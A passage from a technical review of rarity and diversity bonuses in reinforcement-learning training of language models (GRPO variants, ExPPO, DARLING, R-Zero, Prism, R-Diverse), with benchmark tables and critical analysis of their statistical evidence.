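| Count over training | 30.7 | 30.1 | 55.2 | 49.4 |
| Count over training, minus a constant | 32.5 | 32.0 | 55.0 | 49.4 |
| Penalty for repeats within the group | 31.8 | 31.5 | 54.9 | 51.0 |

The basic bonus helped the models solve more problems during training, but it did not reliably improve their test scores. With Qwen2.5-7B, it slightly lowered pass@1 on both training sets. A likely reason is that the model learns nothing from repeating a known wrong answer. Subtracting a constant discourages this repetition, and this version had the best pass@1.

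The within-group penalty had the best final pass@32, which fits the difference between counting answers over training and comparing them within a group. With counts kept over training, a policy can earn the bonus for rare answers by giving one neglected answer eight times and then moving to another, so each group may still lack variety. A within-group penalty discourages that repetition, but the policy can avoid the penalty by giving the same eight different answers on every pass without trying anything new.

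None of the methods raised the best pass@32 by more than a fraction of a point. By the end of training, GRPO had fallen 6.7 points from its best score, compared with 3.9 for the within-group penalty. The penalty therefore mainly slowed the decline, and stopping GRPO at the right time would have given about the same pass@32. This is consistent with the damage from overtraining that Chen and colleagues measured.

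Song and colleagues also analyze a simplified bandit problem in which many reasoning paths lead to a few answers. If learning about one path carries over to every other path with the same answer, the amount of exploration needed depends on the number of answers, not the much larger number of paths. They prove that without this condition, exploration can be as slow as trying the paths one by one. Real models probably fall between these extremes.

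### Surprise instead of clusters

ExPPO, which Jin and colleagues published in October 2026, measures a rollout's rarity by the average surprise of its words, where surprise is the negative natural log of the probability the policy gave each word. If every word had a probability of 0.9, the average surprise is 0.11, and at 0.7 it is 0.36. The policy calculates these probabilities anyway, so training took about as long as with GRPO. However, an ordinary method in unusual wording also counts as rare.

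ExPPO never turns a penalty into a reward, and its final rescaling keeps the total size of the advantages in each group about the same as before.

The researchers compared ExPPO with three similar methods on Phi-3.5-mini, a small model from Microsoft, training it three times with each method. The table shows the share of problems the model solved at least once in 4 to 16 attempts, depending on the test, followed by the standard deviation across runs. All the training problems were mathematical, so the tests on science, general knowledge, safety and truthfulness show whether the model kept its other abilities.

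| Method | Mathematics (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|
| F-GRPO, which gives easy problems less weight | 13.9 ± 5.8 | 42.9 ± 25.4 |
| Unlikeliness reward for correct answers | 21.7 ± 0.8 | 62.8 ± 5.5 |
| REPO-R, which adjusts credit word by word to control entropy | 21.9 ± 1.9 | 66.4 ± 0.4 |
| ExPPO | 25.7 ± 1.3 | 66.3 ± 1.6 |

The mathematics result is fairly strong because the worst ExPPO run beat the best run of every other method. In the other subjects, ExPPO and REPO-R were practically equal.

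A test on Qwen2.5-7B suggests that ExPPO helps mainly by preventing scores from falling during training. GRPO lowered the mathematics score from 44.9 percent to 38.1, while ExPPO raised it to 46.1. In the other subjects, GRPO lowered the score from 76.0 to 59.5, while ExPPO raised it to 77.0. Most of that difference comes from a single safety test, on which the score fell from 84.1 to 32.3 with GRPO but only to 83.7 with ExPPO. ExPPO improved on the untrained model by only about one point, and each method had only one training run.

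### Assigning the credit at random

Jin and colleagues also ran a control to test whether it matters which rollouts receive the extra credit. They calculated ExPPO's advantages as usual, then shuffled them among the correct rollouts for each problem, and separately among the incorrect ones. Each group keeps the same advantages, but a rollout's advantage no longer depends on how rare it was.

The table shows the control alongside different values of the weight λ, all for Phi-3.5-mini after 300 training steps.

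| Setting | Runs | Mathematics (%) | Other subjects (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 1 | 16.68 | 53.15 |
| ExPPO, λ = 0.1 | 1 | 21.68 | 62.56 |
| ExPPO, λ = 0.2 (standard) | 3 | 25.67 | 66.33 |
| Shuffled, λ = 0.2 | 1 | 21.90 | 63.47 |
| ExPPO, λ = 0.3 | 1 | 21.83 | 70.23 |
| ExPPO, λ = 0.5 | 1 | 22.55 | 68.67 |
| ExPPO, λ = 0.75 | 1 | 22.81 | 71.53 |
| ExPPO, λ = 1 | 1 | 23.70 | 66.32 |

The shuffled version achieved 58 percent of ExPPO's gain over GRPO in mathematics and 78 percent in the other subjects. At face value, more than half of the benefit did not depend on which rollouts were rare.

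These shares are rough because GRPO and the control had only one run each. In a separate set of three runs, GRPO's mathematics score had a standard deviation of 6.9 points, more than the control's 5.2-point lead over GRPO. The control could therefore have preserved much more or much less of the true gain.

In mathematics, the results at other weights further weaken the case for rewarding rarity. Unshuffled ExPPO scored about the same as the control at weights of 0.1 and 0.3, and had a clear lead only at the standard weight of 0.2. Part of that lead may be chance, since it would be strange for the method to work much better at 0.2 than at 0.1 and 0.3, but all three runs at 0.2 scored above every other setting. In the other subjects, however, unshuffled ExPPO did clearly better than the control at weights of 0.3, 0.5 and 0.75.

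Shuffling may preserve part of the benefit because it leaves the sum of the advantages unchanged. In one set of updates to Qwen2.5-7B that Jin and colleagues examined, ExPPO raised this sum by 6.3. As with Cue-GRPO, a positive sum weakens common methods most. The shuffled version could therefore discourage common methods without identifying any of them. The researchers did not test this explanation.

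Random clusters also improved scores in Cao and colleagues' experiment, as did random bonuses in Gwak and Ritter's. The main comparisons for Hu and colleagues' strategy clusters and for DARLING include no random control, so they do not show how much of the improvement depends on identifying rare outputs correctly.

### Do the models use more methods?

Higher pass@k does not prove that a model uses more methods. Song and colleagues' bonus improved some pass@k scores even though it cannot favor a rare method of reaching the right answer. In groups of eight rollouts, the within-group penalty raised the number of different answers from 4.8 to 5.4 on problems the model had not yet solved, where all the answers were wrong. The number stayed at 2.3 on solved problems.

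For each of 20 difficult AIME problems, Hu and colleagues collected several human solutions, merged those with the same central idea into one method, and counted how many of these methods appeared among a model's correct solutions in 32 attempts. The trained Qwen2.5-7B used more of the human methods than the untrained model on 4 problems and the same number on 16. On one geometry problem, it found all five methods, while the untrained model found two.

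That is promising but weak evidence. If the two models were equally good, all four differences would still favor the same model one time in eight. A model that answers correctly more often also has more chances to show different methods. Most importantly, the comparison includes no model trained with plain GRPO, so it cannot isolate the effect of rewarding rarity.

In Jin and colleagues' coin problems, each valid set of coins is a different correct answer, so different answers can be counted exactly. In 128 attempts per problem, Qwen3-0.6B gave an average of 5.4 different correct answers after training with GRPO and 6.0 after training with ExPPO. The chance that two correct answers to the same problem differed was 51 percent with GRPO and 58 percent with ExPPO. Accuracy was slightly lower with ExPPO, at 97.7 percent against 98.4, so the increase in variety did not come from more correct attempts.

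On Qwen2.5-7B, the same chance rose from 34 percent with GRPO to 51 percent with ExPPO. On the problems used to compare ExPPO with REPO-R, it was about 56 percent for both, so REPO-R's word-by-word control of entropy produced as much variety among the correct answers as ExPPO's reward for rare rollouts. However, ExPPO was much more accurate, at 34 percent against 15 percent for REPO-R.

The researchers also took a model already trained with ExPPO and gave it one more update with either ExPPO or GRPO. The chance that two correct answers differed fell from 64.0 percent to 62.1 percent with ExPPO and 61.4 percent with GRPO. The difference between the two methods was within the margin of error.

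### A test on image generators

Rewarding rarity can also increase variety in images. In *DiverseGRPO*, Liu, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained two image generators, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux. A scoring model may give slightly higher scores to one kind of face or camera angle, and training then amplifies that difference until most images look alike.

The program sorts the images for one caption into clusters by how similar they look. It then adds a bonus of 0.7 × √(N/n) to each image's quality score, where N is the number of images for the caption and n is the number in that image's cluster. Among 16 images, one alone in its cluster gets a bonus of 2.8, and one in a cluster of nine gets about 0.93.

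In three experiments with image generators, a diversity bonus increased the average visual difference between images by 14 to 19 percent compared with GRPO training. Quality scores also rose slightly, by 0.1 to 3.4 percent.

These generators turn random noise into an image step by step, and the early steps determine most of the composition. Besides the bonus, the new method adds a penalty when the generator departs from its original behavior during those early steps. The comparison method had no such penalty. In a separate test, the penalty alone increased variety and the bonus increased it further, so both appear to help. The researchers used the same measure of visual difference to form the clusters and to judge the results. Variety still declined as training continued, but more slowly than before.

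### Many attempts and hard problems

DARLING's mathematics results show most clearly where a diversity reward helps. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on 10,000 problems and estimated its scores from 256 attempts at each test problem. The table orders the four competitions from easiest to hardest by GRPO's pass@1.

| Competition | pass@1: GRPO | DARLING | pass@128: GRPO | DARLING |
|---|---|---|---|---|
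| OlympiadBench | 42.3 | 45.5 | 70.4 | 74.4 |
| Brumo 2025 | 24.7 | 31.7 | 63.2 | 68.3 |
| AIME 2025 | 19.5 | 20.1 | 53.3 | 62.3 |
| HMMT 2025 | 7.1 | 10.3 | 26.7 | 39.2 |

DARLING's gain in pass@128 grows from 4 points on the easiest competition to 12.5 on the hardest, but its gain in pass@1 follows no such pattern. On average, DARLING added 3.5 points to pass@1 and 7.6 to pass@128. With the larger Qwen3-14B, it added 1.9 and 10.2. AIME 2025 has only 30 problems, so the 9-point gain there amounts to fewer than three problems.

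Hu and colleagues' method shows a similar pattern, with the clearest gains at about 32 attempts or more. A rare approach contributes little to a single attempt because the model seldom uses it, but over a hundred attempts it may solve a problem on which the common approach always fails.

Easy tests leave less room for this benefit. Hu and colleagues' smallest gain was on the medical cases, where the untrained model's average was already above 0.55. Jin and colleagues also trained Phi-3.5-mini to predict what Python programs do. GRPO raised the share of problems solved at least once from 32.1 to 85.9 percent, and ExPPO raised it to 86.7 percent.

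The benefit can also disappear when the training problems are extremely hard. Song and colleagues collected 996 problems that Llama-3.1-8B had failed in all 512 attempts. During training, the model solved more of these problems with their bonuses than with GRPO, but none of the methods meaningfully improved its scores on the test problems.

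## What happens when a model that writes questions is paid for rare topics?

So far, people have supplied the problems and the policy has learned to answer them. A rarity bonus can also reward a policy that writes the problems, to keep it from repeating one kind. In the clearest test of this idea, the questions covered many more topics, but there is only weak evidence that the wider range trained a better problem solver. The earlier warning that a large bonus weight leads to obscure questions comes from the same experiment and is based on four test scores.

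### How a model trains on its own questions

Huang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *R-Zero*, trained a model without any human-written problems. They made two copies of it, a questioner that writes math questions and a solver that learns from them. The copies take turns:

1. The questioner writes a batch of questions, and the solver answers each one ten times.
2. There is no answer key, so the program treats the solver's most common answer as correct. The share of answers that match it, p, serves as the solve rate.
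3. The questioner earns 1 − 2|p − 0.5|, which is highest when half of the answers match.
4. The program groups questions with similar wording and subtracts each group's share of the batch from the reward.
5. After five updates, the questioner writes 8,000 questions. The program keeps those on which three to seven of the ten answers match, and the solver trains on them for 15 updates.

For example, a question with a solve rate of 70 percent gets a reward of 0.6. If it belongs to a group of 32 similarly worded questions in a batch of 128, a penalty of 0.25 reduces the reward to 0.35. Step 4 is therefore already a simple cluster-based diversity rule. Removing it lowered the average score on seven math tests from 49.1 to 45.8.

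Three rounds raised Qwen3-4B's average from 42.6 to 49.1, but a fourth lowered it. Wrong answer labels are one possible cause. Each label is the solver's most common answer, which GPT-4o judged right on 79 percent of questions in the first round and 63 percent in the third. But in a separate check of several model sizes, the smallest model started to decline when 71 percent of its labels were still right, while the 4B model kept improving until only 49 percent were. Huang and colleagues suggest that a loss of variety may be a more basic cause.

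The reward in step 3 can also drop to zero. *Beyond Uncertainty* (2026) points out that this happens once the solver answers every question consistently, leaving the questioner with nothing to learn from.

### How R-Zero's questions narrowed

Mishra measured the narrowing by assigning questions to 128 clusters. The untrained model's questions covered 89 clusters, but only 65 after R-Zero's training. A single cluster held 951 questions, nearly 39 percent of the total. Almost all of them asked for the smallest n that makes one polynomial divisible by another, with small changes to the polynomials from question to question.

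R-Zero's wording penalty is too weak to prevent this. Even if the program had put all the polynomial questions in one group, the penalty would have lowered each question's reward by only about 0.39. A polynomial question with an ideal solve rate would still have received 0.61, while a unique question with a solve rate of 80 percent would have received 0.39.

Dineen, RRV and colleagues (2026) found the same problem in their runs of R-Zero (*Vocabulary Dropout for Curriculum Diversity in LLM Co-Evolution*). Nearly all the narrowing happened between the first and second rounds, and standard measures of repeated wording did not detect it. A survey from November 2026, *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, still lists the loss of variety in self-written tasks as an open problem.

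### Prism's bonus for rare topics

In March 2026, Mishra published Prism, which gives the questioner a rarity bonus based on counts that last through the whole of training:

1. Before training, set the 128 fixed cluster centers by sorting about 12,500 problems from MATH, a standard collection of competition problems.
2. Give every cluster a starting count of 1.
3. After each batch, multiply every count by 0.99, then add 0.01 for each new question in the cluster.
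4. Calculate the bonus from the cluster's count n:

bonus = exp(−n / mean n)

5. Calculate a difficulty gate from the solve rate p:

gate = 1 − |p − 0.75| / 0.4 if p is between 0.5 and 0.9, and 0 otherwise

6. Combine the two:

reward = gate × (1 + λ × bonus)

The gate is 1 for a question that the solver gets right 75 percent of the time, and 0.375 at 50 percent. With the standard weight of 5, the rewards are:

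| Cluster's count compared with the average | Bonus | Reward at a 75% solve rate | Reward at a 50% solve rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 1.00 | 6.00 | 2.25 |
| Half | 0.61 | 4.03 | 1.51 |
| Equal | 0.37 | 2.84 | 1.06 |
| Double | 0.14 | 1.68 | 0.63 |
| Five times | 0.01 | 1.03 | 0.39 |

A question with a 50 percent solve rate from an empty cluster therefore gets a higher reward than a question of ideal difficulty from a cluster with twice the average count. It gets a lower reward than a question of ideal difficulty from a cluster with the average count. A question whose solve rate is outside the permitted range gets no reward, however rare it is.

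Prism's one other change from R-Zero is to start each round with a new questioner, copied from the latest solver, to discard any habits the old one has picked up. R-Zero keeps training the same questioner from round to round. Embedding and sorting the questions adds only 1.7 percent to the training time.

The solver also trains only on questions in the permitted range. Filters like this can matter more than the reward. In *Survive or Collapse* (Pu, Weng and colleagues, 2026), a model wrote short Python programs and learned to predict their output. With a filter that admitted only programs that ran and gave the same output twice, accuracy rose from 14 percent to about 70 percent under all three combinations of rewards tested. Without the filter, it fell below 1 percent under all three. Prism's filter is weaker because it measures only how often the solver's answers agree, so a badly posed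 question can pass if the solver usually gives the same wrong answer.

### Coverage and test scores

| Measure | Untrained model | R-Zero | Prism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Active clusters, out of 128 | 89 | 65 | 107 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.81 | 0.90 | 0.66 |
| Share of questions in the ten largest clusters | 61.2% | 79.5% | 42.4% |
| Entropy (bits) | 4.96 | 3.71 | 5.81 |

The entropy figures are equivalent to an even spread over 31 clusters for the untrained model, 13 for R-Zero and 56 for Prism. Prism therefore covered more topics than both R-Zero and the model it started from.

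These numbers come from the same embeddings and clusters that determined the bonus, so they would not reflect any repetition that the embeddings fail to capture. They are also for Prism as a whole. Mishra reports no coverage for a version with only the bonus or only the fresh questioner, so the contribution of each is unknown.

The solver's scores rose on all seven math tests:

| Test | R-Zero | Prism | Gain |
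|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 92.12 | 93.45 | 1.33 |
| MATH-500 | 79.60 | 81.02 | 1.42 |
| AMC | 57.27 | 61.25 | 3.98 |
| Minerva Math | 52.94 | 56.62 | 3.68 |
| OlympiadBench | 44.59 | 45.58 | 0.99 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.40 | 16.77 | 3.37 |
| AIME 2025 | 9.60 | 12.92 | 3.32 |

Each AIME gain is about one problem in 30. Gains on all seven tests are more convincing than any single gain, but the comparison with R-Zero is flawed. Mishra says the R-Zero scores come from a new run under the same conditions as Prism, yet all seven exactly match the scores Huang and colleagues had published. Two separate training runs would almost never agree so closely, so the table most likely repeats the published scores.

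If Prism was compared with the published R-Zero solver, the two solvers differed in their training settings as well as their questions. R-Zero's solver was trained for 45 updates, and Prism's for 80 at five times the learning rate. More rounds would probably not have helped R-Zero, since its scores fell after the third, but the difference in learning rate could have favored either solver.

Another concern is that Prism's clusters and the MATH-500 test come from the same dataset. The bonus rewards the questioner for covering the topics in MATH, which could help the solver on that test in particular. The results give little sign of this, because the gain on MATH-500 was smaller than on four of the other tests. It still matters for the experiments that vary one part of Prism at a time, because they report only MATH-500:

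| Questioner starts each round as | Without the bonus | With the bonus |
|---|---|---|
| The previous questioner | 79.60 | 80.46 |
| A copy of the latest solver | 79.12 | 81.02 |

The bonus adds 0.86 points in the top row (about four problems out of 500) and 1.90 points in the bottom row (nine to ten problems). A score near 80 percent on 500 problems has a standard error of about 1.8 points, so neither gain is clearly more than chance. The comparison in the top row also changes the target difficulty, because the score without the bonus comes from R-Zero, which aims for a solve rate of 50 percent instead of 75.

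### Did a large weight make the questions worse?

Mishra also trained Prism with four different weights:

| Weight (λ) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 score | 78.32 | 79.80 | 81.02 | 78.80 |

Mishra argues that the lowest weight is too weak to change the questioner's behavior, while the highest makes it favor obscure clusters over good questions. But the only evidence for this is the test scores. Mishra gives no coverage, solve rates or ratings of question quality for a weight of 8, so the experiment can't show whether the questioner reached more obscure clusters or wrote worse questions.

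The scores may not reflect a real effect. The drop from a weight of 5 to a weight of 8 is 2.2 points, or 11 problems. If the two solvers disagreed on 50 of the 500 problems, for example, chance would produce a typical difference of about 1.4 points. Differences between training runs could add to that, and Mishra reports one score per weight, with no repeated runs.

Experiments by Dineen and colleagues with the same family of models suggest how much such scores vary. They averaged three runs per setting, and the standard errors of those averages for trained models on the same test ranged from 0.4 to 2.6 points. The comparison is rough because they sampled answers at random, whereas Mishra reports greedy decoding, which always chooses the most probable next word. Mishra's scoring is also unclear, because one greedy pass over 500 problems can only give a multiple of 0.2 percent, and neither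 78.32 nor 81.02 is one.

The pattern is weak evidence too. If the weight made no difference and the four scores were in random order, there would be a one in four chance that they rose to a peak at one of the two middle weights and then fell. The gap of 2.7 points between the best and worst scores is also about what we would expect from four equally good solvers if chance moved each score by 1.3 points.

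Prism scored 79.12 without the bonus, higher than with a weight of 1 or 8. If a weight of 1 were too weak to have an effect, Prism should have scored about the same with it as with no bonus, but it scored 0.8 points lower. The difference is only four problems, so noise can easily explain it, though noise of that size makes the whole sweep hard to interpret.

### What the reward formula implies

The formula can also be used to test Mishra's explanation. If a large weight leads to poorly chosen questions, it should make the questioner write questions on rare topics even when their difficulty is much less suitable.

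Take an ideally difficult question from a cluster with an average count. Its gate is 1 and its bonus is 1/e, or 0.37, so its reward is 1 + λ/e. A question in an empty cluster has a bonus of 1, so it earns its gate value times 1 + λ. The two rewards are equal when

gate = (1 + λ/e) / (1 + λ)

| Weight (λ) | 1 | 3 | 5 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gate value at which the rare question ties | 0.68 | 0.53 | 0.47 | 0.44 |
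| Lowest solve rate with that gate value | 62% | 56% | 54% | 53% |
| MATH-500 score | 78.32 | 79.80 | 81.02 | 78.80 |

Raising the weight from 5 to 8 lowers the acceptable solve rate by only about one percentage point. That change is hard to detect, because even eight answers per question measure a solve rate only in steps of 12.5 points. The tolerance for poor difficulty grows most between weights of 1 and 3, where the test score rose. Even an infinite weight would lower the acceptable solve rate only to 37%, since the average cluster's bonus grows along with the rare cluster's.

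The weight matters more when a question in an empty cluster is compared with one in a crowded cluster, where the bonus is almost zero. If the two questions are equally difficult, the one in the empty cluster gets six times the reward at a weight of 5 and nine times at a weight of 8. But a weight of 3 is enough to give every permitted question in an empty cluster a higher reward than an ideally difficult question in a crowded one. If that preference ruined the questions, the damage should have appeared at weights of 3 and 5 as well.

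These calculations probably overstate the tolerance, because no cluster's count comes close to zero. Every count starts at 1 and falls by 1 percent per batch. Prism's questioner trains for six steps in each of four rounds, so an unvisited cluster has a count of 0.79 after 24 steps. Mishra does not report the batch size. If each batch had 512 questions, the average count would rise to 1.64 and the unvisited cluster's bonus would be 0.62 instead of 1. The ties would then occur at gate values of 0.69 for a weight of 5 and 0.66 for a weight of 8, and smaller batches would raise these values further.

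If the drop at a weight of 8 is real, larger updates could explain it without any change in topics. The paper's formula for advantages does not divide by the standard deviation, so larger rewards produce larger advantages. An ideally difficult question from an average cluster receives a reward of 1.37 at a weight of 1, 2.84 at 5 and 3.94 at 8. Differences in reward between questions grow similarly, so the updates may be too small at 1 and too large at 8.

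Adam, the usual optimizer, may cancel part of this effect because it divides each step by the recent size of the gradients. Training with a weight of 5 and multiplying all the rewards by 1.4 could separate the two explanations. If the score fell to that of a weight of 8, the cause would be the size of the updates and not the rare topics.

Too much pressure for variety may lower the solver's scores. Dineen and colleagues forced the questioner to vary its questions by blocking a random part of its vocabulary in each batch, rather than by adding a bonus. With 25 percent blocked, the solver's average score rose from 39.4 to 43.8 for Qwen3-8B but fell from 38.3 to 36.5 for Qwen3-4B. With 15 percent blocked, the smaller model's average rose slightly, to 39.3. The researchers conclude that the stronger restriction was too much for the smaller model. About half of that model's drop came from one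 test, AMC, where the standard error was 5.9 points.

### New wording, same mathematics

Prism's clusters are broad, so the questioner can write the same question many times in a rare cluster and earn a bonus until the cluster's count rises. Mishra gives five questions as examples of Prism's variety, and one asks how many ways there are to arrange the letters of "MATHEMATICS" with no two vowels adjacent. A month earlier, Li, He and colleagues (2026) had used that question in *R-Diverse* as an example of repetition, because their questioner had written it three times in slightly different words. Prism may not have repeated the question, but cluster counts alone would not show whether it did.

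Li, He and colleagues found that R-Zero's wording penalty fell during training while real repetition increased. They asked GPT-4o whether each new question was essentially the same as one of the three most similar questions from earlier rounds. The share of duplicates rose from 71 to 84 percent. The penalty missed them because it compares only the wording of questions within the current batch.

Their method, R-Diverse, changes both. A second model translates each question into a short Python program that would solve it, with neutral names for all the objects. A problem about chickens and rabbits and another about cars and wheels then become almost the same program. R-Diverse embeds the programs, stores them throughout training, and subtracts this penalty from the questioner's reward:

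penalty = 0.5 × (highest similarity − 0.5) + 0.5 × (average similarity − 0.25)

Both similarities compare the new question with all the stored ones, and either part counts as zero if it is negative. If the closest stored question has a similarity of 0.9 and the average is 0.45, the penalty is 0.3. The reward for ideal difficulty is 0.5 in this system, so the penalty removes more than half of it. A separate penalty covers repetition in the current batch.

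With R-Diverse, the share of duplicates fell from 59 to 53 percent. That is still more than half, but GPT-4o was told to count any two questions as duplicates if they use the same core technique, and to choose "duplicate" when in doubt.

| Version of R-Diverse | Average on seven math tests |
|---|---|
| Full method | 52.6 |
| Compares wording instead of programs | 50.5 |
| No memory of earlier rounds | 49.6 |
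| R-Zero | 49.1 |

The memory contributed most, but part of its contribution came from R-Diverse mixing old questions into the solver's training rather than from the penalty. Without this mixing, the average was 51.2.

The full R-Diverse method's average is almost identical to Prism's 52.5 on the same tests with the same starting model. R-Diverse did better on Minerva Math, OlympiadBench and AIME 2024, and Prism did better on the other four. On MATH-500, R-Diverse scored 78.8, slightly below R-Zero, even though its overall average was 3.5 points higher than R-Zero's. A sweep that reports only MATH-500 can therefore miss most of the effect of changing the questions. MATH-500 scores are also unstable, moving up or down by 0.8 to 3 points between consecutive rounds of R-Diverse across two model sizes.

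Li, He and colleagues also checked whether the pressure for variety had pushed questions away from the intended difficulty, a check that is missing for Prism's largest weight. They took 200 questions from each of five rounds and measured how often the solver that the questioner had trained against got them right. The rates were between 47 and 51 percent, close to the target of 50, so the questions had stayed near the intended difficulty. For any fixed solver, later questions were generally harder.

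### Discounting crowded clusters

Prism raises the reward for rare questions. Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Ask to Distill*, instead lower the reward for common ones. Their questioner writes problems for distillation, in which a student model answers a question and learns from the probabilities that a teacher model gives to each next word. A good question is one where the teacher disagrees with the student but still gives high probability to words that the student considers likely. The program multiplies a score for this by a factor that discourages long answers and by another that discourages repetition:

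diversity factor = max(0, 1 − λ × cluster's share of the batch)

The clusters group questions with similar wording, as in R-Zero, without a fixed map of topics or any memory of earlier batches. At a weight of 1, a question whose cluster fills half the batch keeps half its reward, while a question alone in its cluster in a batch of 128 keeps more than 99 percent. A question of ideal difficulty that is alone in its cluster can therefore receive about twice as much reward as an equally good one from the crowded cluster. Prism's standard weight allows a reward ratio of up to six.

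The diversity factor appears to help. When the researchers removed it, the accuracy of a 1.5-billion-parameter student trained on the resulting questions fell from 45.0 to 40.8 percent on AIME 2024 and from 35.8 to 29.8 percent on AIME 2025. These scores are averages over three runs, which makes them more reliable than Prism's single scores, but each test has only 30 problems, so the larger drop is about two problems.

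Sun and colleagues also trained students in the same way on questions written with R-Zero's method. Questions from their own method gave higher average scores for all three pairs of student and teacher, by 1.6 to 3.9 points. That advantage reflects the whole reward and not only the diversity factor, since R-Zero also discourages similar wording.

Repeating the process brought little improvement. In a test on programming tasks, the first round of writing questions and training the student raised average accuracy by 11.5 points, while the next two rounds together added 0.44 points. The researchers suspect that the student had already learned most of what this teacher could easily offer. If so, more varied questions would not have helped much either.

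## How does the weight on the bonus trade coverage against quality?

A larger weight makes a policy spread its samples over more clusters, including clusters where its outputs are worse. For two clusters of known quality, a calculation gives the exact split of samples at each weight. In experiments on real models, moderate weights often help, but much larger ones can do serious harm. Most of these experiments report only test scores, so they rarely show how much coverage the policy gained for a given loss of quality.

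### Where the policy settles

As training makes a cluster more common, its rarity bonus falls. The policy stops shifting when task reward plus bonus is the same for every cluster it still visits. It stops visiting any cluster whose total stays lower even with the largest possible bonus.

Suppose outputs in one cluster have a quality of 1.0, outputs in another have a quality of 0.6, and the total reward is

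quality + λ × exp(−n / mean n)

The bonus has the same form as in Prism, but here it is added to the reward instead of multiplying it. If a share q of the samples falls in the poorer cluster, that cluster's count is 2q times the mean and the better cluster's count is 2(1 − q) times the mean. The two totals are equal when

0.6 + λ exp(−2q) = 1.0 + λ exp(−2(1 − q))

When the poorer cluster is empty, its bonus is λ and the better cluster's bonus is 0.135λ. The poorer cluster gains samples only if the difference, 0.865λ, exceeds the quality gap of 0.4, which requires λ to be above 0.46. At λ = 1, outputs in the two clusters receive equal total rewards when the poorer cluster has 24 percent of the samples. Its outputs then receive 0.6 for quality plus a bonus of 0.62, and those in the better cluster receive 1.0 plus a bonus of 0.22.

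| Weight (λ) | Share in the poorer cluster | Chance that two samples are from different clusters | Mean quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0% | 0% | 1.00 |
| 0.5 | 3% | 6% | 0.99 |
| 1 | 24% | 36% | 0.90 |
| 2 | 37% | 46% | 0.85 |
| 4 | 43% | 49% | 0.83 |
| 8 | 47% | 50% | 0.81 |

Most of the change happens between weights of 0.5 and 2. As the weight increases further, the split approaches 50–50 and mean quality approaches 0.8. Mean quality approaches a much lower limit when most clusters are bad. With one good cluster and nine worthless ones, an even spread would have a mean quality of 0.1.

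Only the ratio of the weight λ to the quality gap affects the split. At a weight of 1, the lower-quality cluster would get 43 percent of the samples if its quality were 0.9, but only 3 percent if its quality were 0.2. A single weight therefore produces very different coverage on different problems.

The calculation assumes that the policy can move probability freely between clusters and that the counts match its current behavior. Real policies share parameters between clusters and learn from small, noisy groups, so they will only roughly follow these figures.

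### Bonuses that fade and bonuses that last

Mishra divides each count by the mean so that the length of training does not affect the bonus. If every count doubles, the ratios do not change. In the example, the poorer cluster stays at 24 percent however long training continues.

A bonus of λ/√n, with n counting every visit since the start, works differently. As the better cluster's count grows, its bonus approaches zero. The poorer cluster can then match it only while λ/√n is at least 0.4, which means until it has had (λ/0.4)² visits. That is about 6 visits at a weight of 1 and 100 at a weight of 4. The table shows the poorer cluster's share of all samples so far, if the policy keeps the two totals equal:

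| Samples so far | Relative counts, λ = 1 | 1/√n, λ = 1 | 1/√n, λ = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 24% | 18% | 39% |
| 100 | 24% | 4% | 22% |
| 1,000 | 24% | 0.5% | 6% |
| 10,000 | 24% | 0.06% | 0.8% |

A larger weight only delays the fading of the bonus. A fading bonus works when the goal is to find the single best kind of output, because the policy tries the lower-quality cluster and then leaves it. A model that should still offer several kinds of output after training needs a bonus that lasts.

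A bonus based only on the current group also lasts, but its effect depends on how it is calculated. Song and colleagues found that penalizing repeated answers brought a meaningful improvement, but adding a bonus of 1 for each answer that appeared only once in its group did not. One difference is that the penalty distinguishes an answer given twice from one given seven times, while the bonus is zero for both.

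### A penalty for drifting from the starting model

Many training programs also subtract a penalty when the policy moves away from the model it started as. The usual measure of this drift is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when two models give every output the same probability and grows as their probabilities diverge. With a penalty of strength β, the best policy π satisfies

π(y) ∝ π_ref(y) × exp((r(y) + λb(y)) / β)

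Here π_ref is the starting model, and r and b are the task reward and the bonus for output y. The symbol ∝ means the right-hand side must be rescaled so the probabilities add up to 1. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) analyzes a single update with a solution of this form, but its β is inverted, so a larger value means a weaker penalty.

Because a rarity bonus depends on how often the policy visits each cluster, b changes along with π, and the two have to be solved for together. In the two-cluster example, the poorer cluster's share becomes:

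| Share in the starting model | Penalty (β) | No bonus | λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1 | 2% | 29% |
| 50% | 1 | 40% | 43% |
| 1% | 0.1 | 0.02% | 10% |
| 1% | 1 | 0.7% | 1.5% |

A strong penalty can preserve variety without any bonus, but only variety the starting model already had. It also limits what the bonus can add. When b lies between 0 and 1, the bonus can multiply the odds between two clusters by at most e^(λ/β). That factor is about 22,000 when λ is ten times β, but only about 2.7 when they are equal. A cluster that the starting model never produces stays at zero probability, whatever the bonus weight.

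The same penalty also limits improvement on the task itself. Motwani and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B to write stories, using a frozen copy of the model to judge which of two stories was better. They introduced 13 criteria for the judge one at a time. On the FictionBench writing test, the trained model's stories beat the untrained model's in 73.9 percent of comparisons. With a drift penalty added, the figure was 50.5 percent, close to the 50 percent expected from equally good models.

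### What happens when researchers vary the weight

The clearest damage from a large weight appears in *ExTra* (Hu, Jia and colleagues, 2026), which pays a novelty bonus only to correct answers. The bonus is 1 minus the answer's highest embedding similarity to other attempts in its group and to recent correct answers to the same problem. The program adds it to the advantage after GRPO's usual rescaling. On problems where every attempt fails, it also restarts from a promising part of a failed attempt. The researchers kept that step fixed and trained Qwen3-1.7B with four weights, averaging the scores over six mathematics benchmarks:

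| Weight | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 48.0 | 65.2 |
| 0.5 | 48.2 | 68.2 |
| 1 | 52.0 | 73.2 |
| 5 | 41.6 | 60.9 |

Pass@1 and pass@16 both rose up to a weight of 1 and fell by 10 to 12 points at a weight of 5. A simple trade of quality for coverage would instead have lowered pass@1 and raised pass@16. The paper doesn't report how varied the answers were at each weight, so the lowest-scoring model may still have produced the most varied answers.

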